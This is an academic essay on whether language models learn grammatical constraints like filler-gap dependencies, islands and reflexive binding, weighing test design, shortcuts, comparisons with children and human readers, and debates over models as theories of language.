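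Chang and colleagues also added 100 sentences with adjunct clauses to corpora that already contained thousands, much as Lan and colleagues had added evidence for parasitic gaps. The retrained models still did not fully learn the constraint, although the larger one improved on the flip criterion. Chang and colleagues take this as support for the view that models lack the innate biases of human learners. The support is weak because none of the added sentences contained a filler. A sentence like "The lights went out while she was cooking" doesn't show where the gap for "what" may go, so adding such sentences should have little effect whether or not models lack those biases.

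### Two readings

An empiricist, who thinks general learning abilities are enough, would find it striking that the small models learned anything. The transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena after training on 10 million words, with no built-in grammar and no direct evidence for binding. Their scores on islands and binding rose with more text, and their score on adjuncts reached 91% at 50 million words. If indirect evidence helps learning as much as Dai and colleagues found, the input is richer than the second premise suggests.

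A nativist, who thinks children need innate biases specific to language, would point to the remaining difference between models and children. In one study of reflexives, children aged four to four and a half were right 57.5% of the time, and six-year-olds 89.4%. The transformers still scored 73% after 100 million words, about nine years of speech. On complex noun phrases, children of four to five scored 92.5%, against 42% for the transformers with 50 million words. The comparison is loose, because the children acted out sentences or answered questions about them. On adjuncts, the transformers did better than four-year-olds, who scored 78%. Even the model in which Desai and Nair found a partly shared filler-gap mechanism needed far more text than a child does.

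Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, extend the nativist argument. They treat language models as stand-ins for a future theory of a learner without strong linguistic biases, and object that nobody has specified that theory. If the models fail when trained on as much text as a child hears, they don't support the theory. Their own small models failed on parasitic gaps and on the rule that excludes "Who did you say that loves Sue?", but the test compared different words in the same context, so it has the frequency problem that Pistotti and colleagues found.

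The numbers fit the nativist view a little better for binding and don't clearly favour either side for islands. But the failures of GPT-2-style networks with three random starting points can't establish the fourth premise, which covers every general-purpose method. "As much text as a child hears" isn't a settled quantity either. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, found that one winning BabyLM entry learned from text that was only about 19% transcribed speech, while other studies used only transcribed speech. Most of the models were also trained on their text between three and ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once, usually from a person in a particular situation.

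Even if a model learned both dependencies perfectly from 30 million words, nativists would still have another argument. Much the same islands occur in many languages, including unrelated ones, and a model's success at learning English doesn't explain why. Wilcox and colleagues concede this and expect the strongest arguments on either side to come from comparing languages.

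## What a failed or passed test shows about learned grammar

Claims about what a model could learn from text depend on a step from its test scores to its grammar. When a model fails a test, the reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The two sentences in each pair differ only in grammaticality.
2. A model that had learned the rule would give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.
3. This model does not.
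4. So this model has not learned the rule.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise has failed in at least one known case.

### Failed tests

Marvin and Linzen's pairs with "ever" violated the first premise, because "No students" and "Most students" also differ in frequency. The LSTM failed most of these pairs even though it seemed to have learned something about "ever". The early reflexive tests had a similar problem because "herself" is rare.

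The second premise can be false even when the pairs match perfectly, because a rule may be only one of several influences on a prediction. For example, in the 2021 reading experiment by Wilcox and colleagues, English speakers did not reliably read grammatical reflexives faster than ungrammatical ones on three of the four reflexive tests. The second premise would imply that these readers don't know which nouns "himself" can refer to.

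On BLiMP's filler-gap pairs, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on models' internal states generally did better than the same models' output probabilities, so some of the information that separates the sentences in a pair may never reach the output.

The third premise depends on the test items and the measure. The Google LSTM failed on sentential subject islands in 2019 and passed in 2024, although the network had not changed.

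Word frequency can't explain why LSTMs were misled by a distractor in a relative clause, and neither a bigger network nor more training text fixed this in experiments by van Schijndel and colleagues. Even so, the failure supports the claim that LSTMs don't reliably ignore a distractor in a relative clause, which is much narrower than the claim that they haven't learned Principle A.

### Passed tests

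The argument from success keeps the first premise but replaces the second with the claim that a model *without* the rule would not reliably prefer the grammatical sentence. This claim is false whenever a shortcut gives the right answer. A 5-gram model scored 100% on BLiMP pairs like "Tara thinks that she/\*herself sounded like Wayne", and nobody believes that a table of short word sequences contains Principle A. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, use the existing phrase "right for the wrong reasons" for such models.

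A little probability theory shows how much a result should count. Whatever odds we gave beforehand that a model has the rule, the result changes them like this:

odds after = odds before × P(result | rule) / P(result | no rule)

With invented probabilities, two kinds of test compare as follows:

| | Model with the rule passes | Model without it passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies them by |
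|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local cue favours the grammatical sentence | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Local cue favours the ungrammatical sentence | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |

If a local cue favors the correct sentence, a pass is weak evidence that the model has learned the grammar, and a failure is strong evidence that it hasn't. If the cue favors the incorrect sentence, a pass is strong evidence of learning and a failure shows almost nothing. BLiMP has test sets of both kinds, with a helpful cue in "Tara thinks that she" and a misleading one in "It's herself who Karen criticized". Lan and colleagues' parasitic-gap items are an extreme case of a misleading cue because of the difference in word frequency.

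A model that hasn't learned the grammatical rule could be using any of several shortcuts, and a pass is evidence only against the shortcuts that would have failed. BERT's near-perfect reflexive scores on prepositional phrases and sentential complements rule out always choosing the nearest noun and always choosing the first. They don't rule out choosing the nearest noun that isn't inside a prepositional phrase, which would get both constructions right. That strategy fails on relative clauses, where BERT scored 70%, so BERT wasn't simply following it, but it could have been combining this strategy with a better one.

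Another way to rule out shortcuts is to control the training text. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models on English-like text in which every verb came right next to its subject, so sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table" never occurred. Agreement with the nearest noun and agreement with the subject fit this text equally well. The models learned agreement with the subject, which they can't have copied from examples. Nobody seems to have run an equally clean experiment on reflexives.

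Even when a model passes without shortcuts, it is still unclear what the test measured. In *Schrödinger's tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2022) distinguish syntactic structure from coding properties. Syntactic structure is the abstract hierarchy that constrains how words combine into a meaning. Coding properties are the visible devices that partly express this structure, such as word order, function words and endings. "The dog chased the cat from the room" has much the same structure as its Finnish translation, but English marks the subject by position and Finnish marks it with a case ending. Coding properties also don't always determine the structure. "Old men and women" can have two structures with the same word order, depending on whether "old" describes the women too.

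A reflexive test measures a coding property, the choice between "himself" and "themselves", and researchers infer the structure from that choice. The inference is reasonable when only the right structure would produce the right choice across many constructions. A high score on one construction doesn't support it.

### Does the 2018 contrast hold?

In 2018, models passed tests of filler-gap dependencies and failed tests of reflexives, but the tests used different criteria for success. Wilcox and colleagues counted a filler-gap result as a success if the average interaction was reliably above zero. Marvin and Linzen checked whether the model preferred the correct reflexive in each pair. A model can meet one standard and fail the other. On parasitic gaps, a filler shifted GPT-3's preferences in the right direction in most items, yet GPT-3 still preferred the ungrammatical word in 59% of them.

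BLiMP scores both dependencies pair by pair, so it allows a more direct comparison. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Nora Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, up to July 2025, containing 1,015 results. They had hoped to draw conclusions from the whole collection, but the studies differed too much in what they measured and how, so they turned to BLiMP. They could use English BLiMP scores from 25 articles, only 11 of which reported separate scores for each category.

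The median for agreement between a reflexive and its antecedent was above 85%. The medians for binding, BLiMP's category for the structural conditions on reflexives, and for islands were both below 75%, and islands were among the two worst categories. Anaphora therefore includes both easier and harder phenomena, and is not uniformly easier than filler-gap dependencies. Models match "themselves" to a plural noun more reliably than they work out which noun it has to match. Graichen and colleagues also list both binding and filler-gap dependencies as areas of weaker and more variable performance.

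Models may handle formal relations better than phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. But a simpler possible explanation for the anaphora scores is that BLiMP's anaphor agreement sentences typically have only one noun before the reflexive.

The medians also depend on which models people happened to study. About 30% of the review's results concern BERT, and the overall BLiMP average was 72%. RoBERTa, a larger and more heavily trained relative of BERT, was the best model with complete results, and it matched or beat people in 7 of the 11 categories the review compared. Kulmizev and Nivre object to aggregate scores because they treat syntax as a single thing that a model either has or lacks, and a median over dozens of models has a similar problem. The review covers only transformers, so it can't change the conclusions about LSTMs.

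I don't think the 2018 contrast still holds as a claim about the two dependencies. It does reappear in small models trained on as much text as a child hears, but local word patterns account for part of the lead on islands.

### What standard is fair?

Human performance is a better standard than a perfect score, which people don't reach. Wilcox and colleagues tested people in a 2021 reading experiment with 16 sets of test items, including three on filler-gap dependencies and four on reflexives. Each set had 20 to 25 items, and each item had 30 readers. Readers built each sentence word by word, choosing between two options each time. At the critical word, the alternative was a made-up word, so the right choice was obvious even when the real word was ungrammatical. The experimenters measured how long readers took to choose.

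People and models performed about equally when judged only by the direction of the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical versions. People were faster on the grammatical version more often than chance would predict in 13 of the 16 sets. Sets that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.71 for GPT-2, the Google LSTM and an RNNG. For the Wikipedia LSTM the correlation was 0.45 and not quite significant.

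Readers usually slowed down much more at grammatical violations than the models predicted. Wilcox and colleagues estimated that each extra bit of GPT-2's surprisal added 12 milliseconds to reading time, so a word that was 5 bits more surprising should have slowed readers by about 60 milliseconds. GPT-2's predictions were off by 95 milliseconds on average and the Google LSTM's by 126. GPT-2's surprisal effects would have had to be about four times as large to fall within the human range on 90% of the tests.

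The models' errors in predicting reading times were generally largest for a few constructions that included filler-gap dependencies, and smaller for reflexives. This nearly reverses the 2018 verdicts. The models responded to filler-gap dependencies in the right direction but too weakly, while human readers showed little response to reflexives for the models to match.

Similar scores can still hide different mistakes, since the models' particular trouble with "herself" had no equivalent in people.

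Raphaël Millière, in *Language Models as Models of Language*, discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. In syntax, it would mean demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network while excusing human errors as slips. Large models, unlike people, hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, so in that respect they may be worse models of human performance than small ones. GPT-2 also predicts human reading times better than GPT-3 does.

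In their 2020 study of reflexives, Hu and colleagues argued that anyone asking what models *can* learn should give them a fair chance to show it, whatever the phenomenon. The principle is sound, but if researchers redesign only the tests that models fail, scores will drift upwards whether or not the models know more. Passed tests therefore need re-examining too. Ozaki and colleagues re-examined the 2018 filler-gap result by checking the two halves of the interaction separately, and in that case the success held up.

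### Competence and performance

Excusing a person's slips depends on Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, knowledge of the grammar, and performance, the use of that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical but very hard to follow, and each further embedded clause makes it harder. Most linguists attribute the difficulty to limits on working memory.

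Ziv and colleagues argue that this distinction has no equivalent in current language models. They see nothing in a model's design to suggest that more time or memory would change how it handles such sentences. Tests of chat models by Scheinberg and colleagues complicate this argument. GPT-4o did much better on two difficult BLiMP sets when it reasoned step by step before answering, which looks a lot like knowledge that needed more time. But GPT-3.5 got worse with the same instruction, and both models were judging sentences explicitly, which may draw on different abilities from predicting the next word.

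Millière looks for an equivalent inside the network. In one candidate, the model encodes a feature wrongly in a particular sentence but produces the right output once researchers correct the encoding. In another, several circuits compete to influence the output, and a circuit capable of the right computation is sometimes overridden. Either would justify saying that a model knew a rule but failed to apply it. Researchers have to intervene on the network's internal states to find such cases, because a test score can't show whether the right circuit was overridden or never existed.

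The distinction also supports an objection to the argument from success. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argued in 2021 that if competence and performance differ as much as generative linguists believe, we can learn little about competence from a network trained to imitate performance. Even when a model matches people on a syntactic task and we know how it does so, we can't infer that people do it the same way.

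Millière replies that the objection depends on a wide gap between competence and performance, which many linguists don't accept. Linguists posited a wide gap partly because they believed nobody could learn grammar from exposure to sentences, and the success of language models challenges that belief. Futrell and Mahowald add that linguists have only ever had performance data, and infer competence from acceptability judgments that are also affected by plausibility, length and memory. Controlled experiments allow the same kind of inference about a model.

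That answers the worry that performance data are useless, but Dupre's other point still holds. A test score supports at most the conclusion that the model has a rule that covers these sentences, not that it has the rule people have.

### What a failure could be evidence for

A failure on a well-designed test might mean that this model hasn't learned the rule, that models of this kind can't learn it, or that the training text doesn't contain enough evidence for it. Each of these claims needs a different kind of support.

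A model can fail to learn a grammatical rule even when its training text contains the evidence for it. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order instead of structure. According to Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Ahuja and colleagues later trained language models on the same dataset with a different training objective, and these models learned the structural rule.

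Even many failures cannot prove that a kind of model is unable to learn a rule, because a single success by another model of that kind would refute the claim. Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on parasitic gaps, across-the-board movement and the rule that excludes "Who did you say that loves Sue?" The models' training texts ranged from 8.6 million tokens to about 9 trillion. Seven models mostly preferred the ungrammatical word. The exception was the model with by far the most training, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that was small even by the standards of 2024, when it was released.

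Because word frequency counted against the right answer in these tests, Llama's pass is strong evidence that it learned the grammar, while the other seven models' failures are only weak evidence that they did not. Transformers can evidently get these constructions right. But Llama trained on 9 trillion tokens, which would take a child over 800,000 years to hear at 30,000 words a day, so its success leaves open whether a child's input would be enough. It is also uncertain what such a model learned from. Ziv and colleagues note that recent versions of ChatGPT also seem to handle the "that loves Sue" rule, and suggest that the training text may include linguistics papers about the rule, or that later training with human guidance may have helped.

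Some researchers argue that models couldn't have learned the rule, whatever the tests show. Bolhuis and colleagues call models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald call this the String Statistics Strawman. A probabilistic system can be hierarchical, since a grammar that generates trees can also assign probabilities. A system that learns from strings may also represent more than strings, just as children learn from a stream of sound but can represent more than sounds.

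Mathematical results don't settle the question either. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that a transformer's attention mechanism can't handle unlimited hierarchical nesting unless the network grows with the length of the input. In 2021, Yao and colleagues showed that transformers can process nesting up to a fixed depth, and people can't follow very deep nesting anyway.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for many classes of languages, no learner can be guaranteed to arrive at the right grammar from positive examples alone. Linguists have often taken this to show that children must have innate grammatical knowledge. Millière points out that the theorem's formal model of learning makes strong assumptions that are very unlikely to hold for real children.

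The claim that the text lacks the evidence is the hardest of the three to establish, because testing it requires a learner that would have used the evidence if it had been there. Lan and colleagues took a step toward this by adding 200 sentences to the Wikipedia text, which showed that the network could use direct evidence. Their result doesn't show what a better learner would have found in ordinary Wikipedia text.

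### Theories, proxies and model systems

Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models are theories of human language, and better ones than generative linguistics has produced. Ziv and colleagues think this is clearly wrong. They argue that models don't distinguish competence from performance, supply likelihoods rather than judgments of correctness, and don't explain why human languages have the patterns they do. Probing results from Li and Kim and from Wang and colleagues somewhat weaken the point about correctness.

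Ziv and colleagues take more seriously the idea that a model could be a proxy for a human learner. Suppose a theory says that human learners have only weak linguistic biases. It may be impossible to work out directly what such a learner would get from a million sentences, but we can train a language model, which also lacks strong linguistic biases, on those sentences and see what it learns. On this view, the model needn't learn the rule itself. A flawed approximation would be enough if it showed that the sentences contained the information needed to learn the rule.

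Their complaint that nobody has written the theory down seems right to me, and it applies to failed tests too. If we don't know how the human learner is supposed to work, we can't say that this learner would fail where GPT-2 does.

Futrell and Mahowald place language models between a theory and a proxy, as "model systems" that can be studied in detail and that suggest hypotheses about people. They don't think models replace linguistic theory, which they think still gives the best account of human grammatical knowledge, and they accept that models' internal analyses of sentences can be wrong. They cite vision as a precedent. Networks trained to recognize objects developed edge detectors in their early layers, as the visual cortex does, and their later layers resembled later stages of visual processing. They reason that a hard problem has few good solutions, so two systems that solve it are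 likely to have something in common.

Philip Resnik, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, doubts that this carries over to language. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation, so the same problem can have very different solutions. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could probe. They would, but they would mostly learn which mechanisms are possible. For example, Boguraev and colleagues found that several filler-gap constructions share a mechanism in Pythia models, much as they do in most grammatical theories. This makes a shared mechanism in people a more attractive hypothesis, but it doesn't test it.

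Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, reply that the models' limited success falls short of formal theory on both what human languages are like and how children's learning proceeds. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Gary Lupyan calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how well they fit one theory of language. His objection is stronger where linguists disagree about the facts, as they do over some islands, than for tests of reflexives and simple fillers and gaps, where speakers' judgments support the labels whichever theory one prefers.

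Researchers disagree most sharply about whether models learn unnatural languages as easily as natural ones. If they do, a model's success with English islands does little to explain why so many languages have islands. Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 learned English more easily than any of the artificial distortions of English they tried. Ziv and colleagues ran similar experiments with a smaller transformer on English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. Reversing the words of each sentence from a random point onwards made the language harder to learn, but swapping the first and third words made all four languages slightly easier to learn, even though no known language works that way.

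Futrell and Mahowald think a model can be informative even if it learns impossible languages. They cite a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. They propose that learners, human or artificial, may have soft preferences for some grammars instead of hard limits on which ones they can learn, and that some of these preferences may not be specific to language. Soft preferences could produce a worldwide pattern if each generation slightly favoured the easier grammar. Ziv and colleagues agree that such results would be best used in a model of that process, which they leave to future work.
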